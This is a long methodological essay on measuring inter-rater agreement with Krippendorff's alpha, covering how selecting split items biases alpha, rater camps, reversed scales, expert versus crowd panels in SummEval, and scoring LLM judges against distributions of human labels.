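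You can predict the human column without seeing any labels. If the three labels are equally common, expected disagreement is 0.667. A 4-1 split has an observed disagreement of 0.4, so alpha is 0.40. A 3-2 split gives an alpha of 0.10. A 3-1-1 split has seven mismatched pairs out of ten, so alpha is −0.05. The "three agree" group mixes 3-2 and 3-1-1 splits, and in the proportions above it should have an alpha of about 0.07.

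The reported values are 0.39, 0.04 and −0.06. They are slightly lower, probably because the labels weren't quite equally common. Elangovan and colleagues also report values of 0.40, 0.07 and −0.05 for Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance.

(Five raters can also split 2-2-1. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) notes that such items have no majority label in MNLI, which explains why they are missing from these groups.)

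The arithmetic also works for three raters. In QAGS, a dataset where people judged whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles, raters split 2-1 on 34% of items. Human-human alpha on those items was −0.34, close to the predicted −0.33.

Claude Sonnet 3 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably score differently, but the human column would stay the same because it depends only on the splits.

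The model column is informative, but neither end of it has a fair human score to compare with. Elangovan and colleagues argue that if a model approximated the human majority, the gap on unanimous items would be close to zero, and they found a gap of 0.17. Unanimous items are a good place to look for a model's mistakes, but a new human wouldn't score 1.00 on them either.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) provides some evidence of this. They took 100 items that all five original raters had agreed on from SNLI, the similar dataset, and collected 50 new labels for each. The entropy of the new labels, which measures how spread out they are and is zero when everyone agrees, averaged 0.31, compared with 0.80 on items where only three of the five had agreed. The unanimous items were much clearer, but the new raters still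 disagreed about some of them. So some of the 0.17 is probably human noise, and working out how much would require new raters.

With ordered ratings, selecting the items that all three raters scored differently doesn't fully determine alpha, because three different ratings can be close together or far apart. In SummEval, three experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5. On the summaries to which all three gave different ratings, ordinal alpha was 0.19 for coherence and −0.09 for relevance, compared with 0.55 and 0.40 on all summaries.

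### A random labeller that seems to beat the humans

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated two human raters, who gave yes/no labels that matched on some items and differed on others, and a third labeller that chose at random. They did the same with ratings from 1 to 3. When a large share of the items had conflicting labels, the random labeller seemed to agree with the raters better than the raters agreed with each other. As the share of consistent items grew, the random labeller's weakness became obvious.

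Their explanation is that when two yes/no labels differ, a third label has to match one of them, so it can't do worse than the humans did. The formula for alpha gives the same result. If the two raters differ on a share u of evenly mixed items, human-human alpha is 1 − 2u:

| Items on which the two raters differ | Human-human alpha | Random labeller's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
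| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The random labeller is equally useless in every row. It outscores the humans in the last two only because their alpha has dropped below zero. Two raters would hardly ever differ on 75% of a whole dataset of yes/no items, since two people flipping coins would differ on only about 50%. Rows like these arise mostly when someone has selected which items to include.

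This makes a random labeller a useful test. An evaluator can simulate one by shuffling the model's labels across the items in the subset and recomputing alpha. If alpha with the shuffled labels is higher than alpha among the humans, the human alpha is not a valid standard for judging the model.

### Causes other than selection

If the items were not selected because their labels were split, an alpha near or below zero needs another explanation. Systematic disagreement is one of several possible causes, and each requires a different check.

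Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out. With two raters and 100 evenly mixed items, a true alpha of zero will often come out between −0.20 and 0.20, so the first step is to compute a confidence interval by resampling items. Sampling error is larger in very small groups. Elangovan and colleagues grouped some chatbot comparisons by how much the humans agreed, and got human-human alphas of −0.27 from five items and −0.12 from two. On a single item, alpha is always exactly 0 unless the raters are unanimous, because observed and expected disagreement are computed from the same labels. Two of their groups had only one item, and both have an alpha of 0.00.

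Rare labels can push alpha just below zero even when agreement is high, as with the two raters who each flagged two different replies. This can happen even on the clearest items in a dataset. In one of the chatbot comparisons, all the raters agreed on 26 items, and on 24 of them they preferred GPT-3.5-turbo to a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 3 picked GPT-3.5-turbo every time, so it matched the humans on 92% of the items, but its alpha was −0.02.

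If the human reference has the same label on every item, model-human alpha can't be above zero. In one example from Elangovan and colleagues, people rated the naturalness of chatbot replies from 1 to 3, and the median rating was 3 on all 60 replies. Llama-3-70B matched the median on roughly 60% of the replies but got an alpha of −0.20. Counting how often the humans used each label shows whether this is happening.

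Some items are coin flips, on which raters would divide evenly however many of them there were. Alpha on these items is close to zero, but there is no reason for it to be clearly negative. The splits are a good way to check this. If five raters flip coins, 62.5% of items will split 3-2, 31% will split 4-1 and 6% will be unanimous. Alpha is clearly negative only if the splits are more even than that overall.

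Raters can split evenly on an item because it is ambiguous or because they are careless. To make sure raters worked carefully on hard items, Nie and colleagues hid clear items among them. One item in ten came from a set on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed, and the researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. Accuracy on the clear items levelled off at around 92%. If raters do that well on the clear items and still split evenly on the rest, ambiguity is a more likely cause than carelessness.

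### Two camps on one panel

Raters may also disagree consistently because they understand the task differently. Suppose the subset is half replies about dangerous doses and half rude jokes. Raters A, B and C think "harmful" means that someone could get hurt, so they flag the replies about doses and pass the jokes. Raters D and E think it is about tone, so they do the opposite. Each rater follows their own reading 90% of the time.

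Human-human alpha for the five is −0.13. Alpha for each pair of raters shows why:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| B | | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| C | | | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| D | | | | 0.64 |

The raters are fairly reliable, but they are answering two different questions. The company should rewrite the instructions or treat the two readings as separate labels. Collecting more labels with the same instructions won't help.

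A single model-human alpha is misleading here too. A model that always follows the "someone could get hurt" reading gets 0.80 against A, B and C and −0.80 against D and E. The average of 0.16 makes the model look poor, even though it agrees with A, B and C better than they agree with each other.

The table of pairs also separates camps from the other explanations, which can produce similar overall values:

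| Five raters, evenly mixed yes/no labels | Overall alpha | Alpha for pairs of raters | Share of 3-2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone kept only the 3-2 splits | −0.20 | −0.20 for every pair | 100% |
| All items are coin flips | 0.00 | 0.00 for every pair | 62.5% |
| Camps of three and two | −0.13 | 0.64 within a camp, −0.64 between camps | 84% |
| Four raters are right 80% of the time and the fifth uses the scale backwards | 0.07 | 0.36 among the four, −0.36 with the fifth | 49% |

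The first row assumes raters who are equally good and make independent mistakes. Each pair's alpha has an interval of about ±0.15 to ±0.20 on 100 items, so a single odd value is too noisy to interpret, but a pattern across all ten pairs can be informative.

On a crowdsourcing platform, two workers may have only a few items in common, too few for a table like this. You can still group raters by a known trait, such as training or country, and compute alpha within each group and for everyone together. *Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance* (2019) did this with experts and non-experts who labelled 1,200 images from historical videos. For some concepts, such as "waiting line" and "military parade", agreement across the two groups was slightly lower than agreement within either group. If alpha across groups is much lower than alpha within each group,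 the groups probably understand the task differently.

Two camps of raters push alpha below zero only when each item has raters from both, as on a fixed panel. If a platform assigns workers to items at random, true human-human alpha is the average of s² from the section on ceilings, or its equivalent for uneven labels, so it can't be negative. Two equally large camps would bring it to zero. A clearly negative alpha on randomly assigned crowd labels is therefore a reason to check whether someone selected the items.

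Unclear instructions seem to have caused some of the disagreement in the data Nie and colleagues collected. Suppose one sentence mentions a woman on a bench and the other a man on a bench. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same person, but neutral if they may describe different people. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) points out that the raters had no explicit instruction on this and used their own judgement. When it was clear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing, raters agreed more on "contradiction" versus "neutral" but less on "entailment" versus "neutral". This doesn't show that the raters formed stable camps, since the same person may have decided differently from one item to the next.

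*Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement to use alongside alpha, partly to help researchers improve their instructions. The table of pairs gives much of the same information more simply.

### A reversed scale

A rater who reads 1 as "most harmful" when it means "least harmful" has a negative alpha with everyone else. One such rater on the five-person panel in the table above lowers human-human alpha from 0.36 to 0.07. On a panel of three, one such rater would lower it to −0.12.

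Reversing the suspected rater's labels and recomputing alpha can help show whether they had the scale backwards. If the negative values become positive and about as large as the other raters' values, they probably did. A rater with opposing views would produce the same result, so it's best to confirm the mistake with the rater or with a few clear items before correcting anything.

Models can have this problem too. Bavaresco and colleagues had models judge the safety of the DICES chatbot conversations. GPT-4o's Cohen's kappa with the crowd's labels was −0.22 on the set of 350 conversations and −0.24 on a set of 990. Elangovan and colleagues got an alpha of −0.25 between Llama-3-70B and the majority label on the 350, and they divided the conversations by how many raters had chosen the majority label:

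| Raters who chose the majority label | Human-human alpha | Model-majority alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.02 | −0.11 |

Noise in the human labels can't explain this, because the model does worst where the humans agree most. The model's strictness can't fully explain it either, because GPT-4o's Cohen's kappa, which allows for differences in strictness, was also negative.

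Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the low scores on safety tasks partly to guardrails, the training that makes models avoid sensitive subjects. Refusals alone wouldn't push kappa below zero, since the researchers replaced invalid answers with random labels, which pull kappa towards zero. Guardrails could still push it below zero if they made a model call a conversation unsafe because the user was hostile, even when the chatbot had responded well.

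A simpler possibility is that "yes" meant "unsafe" in the human labels and "safe" in the models' labels. Anyone who gets a result like this should compare the prompt with the original rating form, then swap "yes" and "no" in the models' labels and recalculate alpha.

### Choosing ambiguous items with different raters

The best way to correct for selection is to choose the ambiguous items using one group of raters and compute alpha on another group's labels. Alpha on the subset can then take any value, and it reflects how ambiguous the items are.

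On the panel where every rater is right 80% of the time, five new raters would get a human-human alpha of 0.36 on the 3-2 replies, the same as on the whole dataset. This is the correct result, because these replies are no harder than the others. If raters instead all labeled half the replies correctly and guessed at random on the other half, every 3-2 reply would come from the random half, and the new raters would get an alpha of 0 on those replies.

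Nie and colleagues had 100 new raters label each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The MNLI items are essentially the "three agree" group from earlier. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

Some of these items weren't ambiguous. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters had to decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said it does, but 93 of the 100 new raters said you can't tell. Other items do divide people. The new raters split 50-50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

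To see how stable the new labels were, Nie and colleagues had another 100 raters label 200 items from each set. The two large panels had the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Two panels would match only about half the time on a true coin flip, so at most about 28% of these MNLI items can be coin flips, even though the original labels made all of them look as ambiguous as five raters can.

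Noise in the original five labels doesn't explain every changed majority label, because the new raters passed stricter quality checks and may have had different instructions.

Researchers still use this dataset, ChaosNLI, to test models on disputed items, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). That paper says some items were included because models' predictions differed from the majority label, but Nie and colleagues describe only the three-out-of-five rule for SNLI and MNLI. The difference would matter because choosing items that models got wrong makes similar models look worse than they are.

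If each item already has five labels, you can avoid paying for new raters by using three of the raters to find the items that split 2-1 and computing alpha from the other two. You can repeat this for all ten ways of choosing the three raters and average the results. When you compute the model's alpha against one rater, that rater should also be one of the two not used to select the items.

Another option is to choose the subset by something other than votes, such as topic or question. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on human answers to five questions about 300 TikTok posts. They put the two questions with an alpha of at least 0.667 in an agreement group and the other three, with alphas from 0.38 to 0.55, in a disagreement group. Each question keeps all its posts, including the unanimous ones, so the grouping doesn't determine alpha the way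 selecting posts with split votes would.

*SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable answers to them, shows how alpha can behave on an ambiguous subset whose items weren't selected for rater disagreement. *SQuARe* sent ambiguous answers to raters over several rounds. Alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28, and the share of unanimous items fell from 68% to 46%. The later items were clearly harder, but alpha stayed well above zero.

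### Keeping the whole dataset's expected disagreement

Even when different raters choose the items, a subset can have an unusual mix of labels, which changes its expected disagreement. Suppose the company's replies are half about medicine and half about sport, and two raters differ on 20% of each. Half the medical labels and 10% of the sport labels are "harmful". Alpha is 0.60 for medicine and −0.11 for sport, although the raters disagreed equally often.

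*The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (2019) reports that alpha for English comments about LGBT topics was ten points lower than for comments about migrants. Observed agreement was the same, so the whole difference came from higher chance agreement for the LGBT comments.

Dividing each subset's observed disagreement by the expected disagreement of the whole dataset avoids this. In the example, 30% of all labels are "harmful", so expected disagreement is 0.42, and alpha is 0.52 for both topics. The average of the subset alphas, weighted by number of labels, then equals the overall alpha. In MNLI, where expected disagreement is 0.667, the groups in which five, four and three raters agree get alphas of 1.00, 0.40 and 0.07. Their weighted average is 0.70, the reported figure for the whole dataset. For ordinal alpha, the distances between ranks should also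 come from the whole dataset.

The sport replies' own alpha of −0.11 shows that the raters can't reliably tell which sport replies are harmful, which matters if the company plans to moderate sport separately. The other version, 0.52, shows only that the raters disagree no more about sport than about medicine. A paper can use either version, but it should use the same one for the humans and the model.

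This remedy does nothing about selection. The 3-2 replies would still get −0.20 if the whole dataset were evenly mixed.

### Reporting the splits

Papers should also report how many items had each split and how often the model gave the majority label on them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 language-processing papers and found that they often leave out even the agreement values, especially when people are evaluating a model's output.

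For the panel where every rater is right 80% of the time, a report on 1,000 replies could look like this:

| Split | Replies | Model that is always right gives the majority label | Sixth rater gives the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 328 | 328 | 262 |
| 4-1 | 416 | 410 | 329 |
| 3-2 | 256 | 205 | 174 |

If the labels are evenly mixed, readers can calculate human-human alpha from the splits. Observed disagreement is (416 × 0.4 + 256 × 0.6)/1,000 = 0.32 and expected disagreement is about 0.5, so the panel's alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36.

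The MNLI comparison had no sixth rater like the one in the table above. Claude Sonnet 3 gave the majority label on 61% of the items where three of the five raters had agreed, and the only human figure to compare this with is 60%, which is three out of five. In the table, an ordinary extra rater gives the majority label on 68% of the 3-2 replies, so a model that did so on 61% would be worse than a person, despite exceeding the 60% figure.

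## Deciding what to do when the human labels cannot settle the question

If the company has counted its splits and found a human-human alpha of 0.36, it has to decide whether to throw the labels away, improve them or use them differently. Researchers disagree about how low alpha can go before labels stop being useful, and some think a low alpha isn't a defect.

### Krippendorff's cut-offs

Krippendorff advises relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions from labels between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding the rest. With evenly mixed yes/no labels, two raters with an alpha of 0.80 differ on 10% of items, and two with an alpha of 0.667 differ on about 17%. The company's raters differ on 32%. The cut-offs are conventions for when nobody knows how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. If they would be serious, the minimum should be higher.

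The best argument for requiring a minimum alpha is that the labels have no answer key. Krippendorff (1992) argues in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* that without a standard to compare the data with, reproducibility is the only criterion anyone can measure. If the labels are not reproducible, there is no other evidence that they describe the replies rather than the raters.

The ATLAS.ti guide by Krippendorff suggests asking the analyst what each label meant. A "harmful" label from the company's panel could mean that the reply might injure someone, that it was rude, or that a crowdworker clicked the wrong button. If the company rates one chatbot as more harmful than another, it won't know which of the three it has measured.

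### The case against fixed cut-offs

Wong and colleagues call absolute agreement thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced data on subjective topics. They criticize the minimum of 0.6 that many journals took from a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, but their objection applies even more strongly to the 0.667 threshold for alpha because it is higher. They report that agreement is typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for comparing how satisfied users are with two versions of a product. Even the best labels anyone could collect on such topics might therefore fall below 0.667.

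Their facial expression data also show how much a pass or a fail can depend on who did the rating. For "contemplation", agreement was 0.05 among raters in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, although all three groups saw the same videos and used the same form. Only the Kuala Lumpur labels would pass. But the raters there barely agreed with those in the other two cities (0.04 in both cases), so the pass would have misled anyone who wanted labels that hold across countries.

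Wong and colleagues think strict thresholds have also led researchers who expected to miss them to stop measuring agreement. Agreement was never reported for several of the most cited datasets in machine learning, including ImageNet and SQuAD.

Instead of a fixed minimum, they propose comparing the crowdworkers with people the company trusts, such as its own safety specialists. At least two specialists would relabel each reply in a random sample. If the crowdworkers agree with one another much less than the specialists do, the instructions may be vague or some crowdworkers unqualified. If the crowdworkers agree much more, they may have colluded, or the instructions may have oversimplified the task. The company would also check how much the two groups agree with each other.

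This proposal's weakness is that matching the specialists may not be enough. If the specialists barely agree with one another, as the raters in Mexico City and Budapest barely agreed about "awe", a single label will be close to worthless even if the crowdworkers match them.

### What the labels are for

Knowing how the company will use the labels settles part of this dispute. Suppose 10% of chatbot A's replies and 20% of chatbot B's are truly harmful, and a single crowdworker labels each reply and is right 80% of the time. The crowdworkers will flag about 26% of A's replies and 32% of B's. Alpha between two such crowdworkers would be about 0.22, far below the usual cut-offs, but with enough replies the labels still put the two chatbots in the right order. The same labels would be unsuitable for deciding which replies to delete, because most of the flagged replies would be harmless.

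Even the ranking depends on the crowdworkers making the same kinds of mistakes about both chatbots. If chatbot B is friendlier and people mistake friendliness for safety, the ranking could reverse, and you couldn't tell from alpha.

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that researchers working on labels for educational AI use agreement to find where raters disagree and sharpen the definitions there, rather than as a mechanical pass mark. It also recommends checking whether the labels predict the outcome that matters. The company could check, for example, whether the replies its raters flag are the ones that users complain about.

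Many projects already go ahead with labels that Krippendorff would discard. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), raters judged how well two AI tutors taught, and alpha was 0.36 for one tutor's replies and 0.33 for the other's. The researchers took a majority vote on each reply that had at least three raters. Averaging three raters at that level would give a reliability of about 0.6, which is much higher than for a single rater but still below Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.667.

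### Disagreement as information

A third group of researchers thinks it is a mistake to discard labels because raters disagree, which they call human label variation. According to Narayanan's summary, Barbara Plank argues in a 2022 paper that this disagreement is useful information and shouldn't be treated as error.

The case for keeping disagreement in the labels is strongest when groups of people really differ on a question. Ruiz and colleagues point out that some phrases are acceptable in one group and offensive in another. A majority vote keeps only the larger group's view, and a model trained on the result will reproduce it. If 40% of a company's users would find a joke hurtful, the company probably wants to know that, even though the majority label is "harmless".

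A split among five raters is a poor measure of how people in general would divide. If 60% of all possible raters would call a reply harmful, the share in a random panel of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 100 raters, it will typically be off by about 5 points. Some splits also come from careless rating.

Someone who treats a split among annotators as information is still claiming that another panel would split in roughly the same way. Krippendorff's demand for reproducibility therefore still applies, but to the share of annotators who chose each label instead of to the individual labels. These shares can be reliable even when single labels aren't.

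How much disagreement to accept also depends on the question. Elangovan and colleagues say answers should vary from person to person when people rate how readable a text is, and vary less when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. The company's word "harmful" covers both kinds of question. A pharmacist can look up whether a dose is dangerous, but whether a joke is cruel depends more on who hears it.

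### Hiring more raters

The Spearman-Brown formula, turned around, gives the number of raters whose average would reach a target reliability:

raters needed = target / (1 − target) × (1 − alpha) / alpha

Here alpha is human-human alpha, with interval distances if the labels are ratings. Rounded up, the results are:

| Human-human alpha | Raters per item for 0.667 | Raters per item for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
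| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.36 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 76 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The company has five raters per reply, so the share of "yes" answers already has a reliability above 0.667, and three more raters would bring it to 0.80. When alpha is zero, averaging more raters does not help, because they agree no more than chance would predict.

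These numbers apply to average ratings, which for yes/no labels means the share of raters who said yes, but not to majority labels, which can stay unreliable no matter how many raters vote.

A small pilot estimates alpha too imprecisely to show how many raters to hire. If two raters label 100 evenly mixed replies and get an alpha of 0.20, the confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.39. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 could take anywhere from 7 to several hundred raters. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 replies.

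More raters per reply may also be the wrong way to spend the money. Suppose the company can afford 4,800 severity ratings, human-human alpha is 0.20, and it wants to estimate the average severity of a chatbot's replies. Buying one rating on each of 4,800 replies gives a confidence interval half as wide as buying 16 ratings on each of 300 replies, because measuring each reply more precisely doesn't make up for sampling so few replies.

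Elangovan and colleagues similarly concede that one label per item can be enough to find out which of two models people prefer, if the preference is overwhelming. The company would still need several raters on a few hundred replies to estimate alpha.

Extra raters also can't correct a mistake that all of them make, such as calling the painkiller replies harmless.

### Better instructions

Clearer instructions help when raters interpret the question differently. For the two camps in the previous section, a sentence of explanation could raise alpha from below zero to above 0.6. Instructions can't give raters medical knowledge or a shared sense of humour, although they can specify whose sense of humour to apply.

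Raters sometimes agree more after the instructions are revised, for reasons that have little to do with the revision. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, discussions about how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus all inflate agreement.

The three experts who rated the SummEval news summaries had an alpha of 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's first-round scores. Some of that rise may have come from correcting slips and some from deferring to one another, and alpha can't separate the two. To test new instructions, the company should give them to people who haven't worked on the project and measure alpha among those people.

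Narrower definitions usually raise agreement too. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* cites an earlier set of safety judgements in which alpha was 0.37 when raters judged whether something broke a general rule against harm, and 0.53 when they judged whether it broke any of several specific harm rules. This fits the idea that specific questions are easier to answer consistently, but the two sets of labels may also have differed in how common violations were, which changes alpha by itself.

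Changing the instructions can raise alpha but make the labels less useful. If the company defined "harmful" as "contains a swear word", alpha would be close to 1, but raters would pass the sleeping pills reply every time. After changing the instructions, the company should therefore check that raters still flag the replies it was originally worried about.

### Expert raters

Experts help when crowdworkers lack the necessary knowledge. A pharmacist would catch the painkiller replies that all five crowdworkers missed. Averaging the labels or rewording the instructions would not work as well.

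Experts don't always agree with one another, though. In SummEval's first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the 0.49 among five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. And on some questions, such as whether a joke is hurtful, it isn't clear who the experts would be, because no profession has special authority over the answer.

Using experts also narrows whose judgement the labels represent. Krippendorff wants raters to represent the people who will act on the data. Labels from safety specialists are evidence of what other safety specialists would say, which may be what a company needs to enforce its own policy. They are weaker evidence of what its users would find harmful. Thomas and colleagues ask papers to report the raters' expertise and how they resolved disagreements, which at least lets readers see what kind of judgement the labels reflect.

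### Two reliable panels that disagree

SummEval shows how much this choice can matter. The dataset has 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers followed the same instructions to rate each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 language models rate the summaries too, then compared their scores with each panel's averages.

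The same scores from the largest model, on the same summaries, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A researcher who used only one of these groups would call the model a decent judge or a worthless one, depending on the group.

Both panels were reliable, so correcting for noise in the labels does not close the gap. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. Dividing the model's correlation with the crowd on coherence by the crowd's ceiling, 0.91, leaves it at about 0.03.

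The model's quality doesn't explain its low correlation with the crowd either. The experts' averages correlated with the crowd's at 0.07 at most, so the experts predicted the crowd no better than the model did. Narayanan also tried models of six sizes, the largest 64 times as big as the smallest. Correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 across that range, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

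The crowdworkers were responding to something consistent, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. To find out what it was, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's average ratings came from which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on which quality they were rating, and about 1% for the crowd, which is what random ratings would give. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% by chance.

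So the crowd's ratings contain almost no information about which system writes better summaries, even though most people use SummEval to compare systems. Picking the best system from the crowd's averages would be mostly random.

Narayanan tested several explanations. The crowd's ratings hardly depended on the summary's length. They also didn't follow the experts' overall opinion, as they would have if crowdworkers had formed one general impression of the summary and repeated it for all four qualities. The crowdworkers weren't obviously careless, since the project screened them, required native English speakers and paid about $12 an hour on average. The cause remains unknown, but Narayanan suspects the way the project collected the ratings.

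A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five ratings in each row would still agree with one another, and they would depend slightly on the article but not at all on the system. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Narayanan's check of the data, which reproduces the published alphas, couldn't detect it, because alpha would be the same either way.

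A researcher who chose between the panels by alpha in the first round would have picked the crowd, which would have been a bad choice for comparing systems. This doesn't mean the experts are right in general, and Narayanan says only that the two panels aren't interchangeable. For the company's purposes, the most useful check is whether the labels pick up a known difference. It could mix in replies from an old chatbot with a bad safety record and see whether the raters flag them more often.

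Few published datasets allow a comparison like this. Narayanan examined 13 that people use to test models as judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to compare two panels item by item. DICES came close because every rater labelled every conversation, but all its replies come from a single chatbot. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 publish only the three labels that agree best out of up to five, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

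### Comparing distributions of labels

If the company decides that the raters' disagreement is real and worth keeping, it can score the model against how the raters' labels were split instead of against a single label. This requires a model that gives a probability or answers each question many times.

Three of five raters called the sleeping pills reply harmful. If a model calls it harmful in 90% of its answers, the squared difference between the two shares is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences over all the items, and zero is a perfect match.

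Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, so it also works with more than two labels. You first average the two distributions, which here gives 75% "harmful" and 25% "not harmful". For each side, you then take every label's share, multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the averaged share, and add up the results:

- **Raters:** 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.078
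- **Model:** 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.105

The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.091. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no labels in common.

Here is how different answers to the sleeping pills reply would score:

| Model calls the reply harmful | Brier score | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 |
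| 50% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Never | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The model that flips a coin scores better on both measures than the one that always gives the majority label. This ranking is reasonable if the company wants to know how divided people are, but it would be a poor way to choose a model for deleting replies.

With three or five raters, each item's distribution is very rough. If the true share is 60%, even a model that predicts it exactly would get an average Brier score of about 0.05 against panels of five. Elangovan and colleagues deal with this by pooling items into bins. They put items whose majority label is "harmful" in one bin and those whose majority label is "not harmful" in another. For ratings, they bin by the median. They then measure the divergence between all the human labels and all the model's labels in each bin,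 and average the divergences, weighting each bin by its number of items.

Binning can hide serious mismatches, as they acknowledge. Suppose a bin holds ten replies, five that all the raters labeled "harmful" and five that split 3-2 in favor of "harmful", so 80% of the human labels are "harmful". A model that says "harmful" 60% of the time on the unanimous replies and 100% of the time on the split ones also averages 80%. Its binned divergence is 0, even though its rates for the two groups are the reverse of the raters'.

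A useless model can do well on this measure too. If 80% of the human labels in every bin match the majority, a model that flips a coin scores about 0.07, which is better than the 0.11 for a model that always gives the majority label. Elangovan and colleagues present binned divergence as a supplement to other measures and recommend reporting agreement on the clear items next to it. The score of a coin-flipping model should be reported there as well.

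Sometimes the distributions of the ratings are the most informative evidence. On SummEval's coherence ratings, Mistral Large v2 had an ordinal alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median, slightly below the experts' 0.55 with one another. Elangovan and colleagues plotted the ratings and found that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 on over 24% of the summaries.

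In their study of TikTok posts, Ruiz and colleagues used Krippendorff's lower cut-off to choose between the two approaches. They scored models against the majority label on the two questions that met the cut-off, and used the Brier score and Jensen-Shannon divergence on the three that didn't. This is a sensible use of the cut-off because it keeps the unreliable questions in the study and changes only what counts as a good answer.

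They conclude that larger models did best where humans agreed, while medium-sized ones often matched the spread of human opinion better. For example, on whether a post was intolerant, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the 72-billion-parameter one (lower is better). But the smaller model may have given fewer "yes" labels overall, as it seems to have done on political content, where it missed 28% of the posts. The larger Qwen model did better on the other two disputed questions.

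The scores on those two questions are also poor in absolute terms. A model that answered 50% to everything would never have a Brier score above 0.25, because it would never be more than 50 points from the human share. On whether a post's main purpose was to amuse or provoke, all six models scored between 0.26 and 0.38, so the ranking on that question compares models that all did worse than a constant guess. A paper that reports distribution scores should include the score of such a guess.
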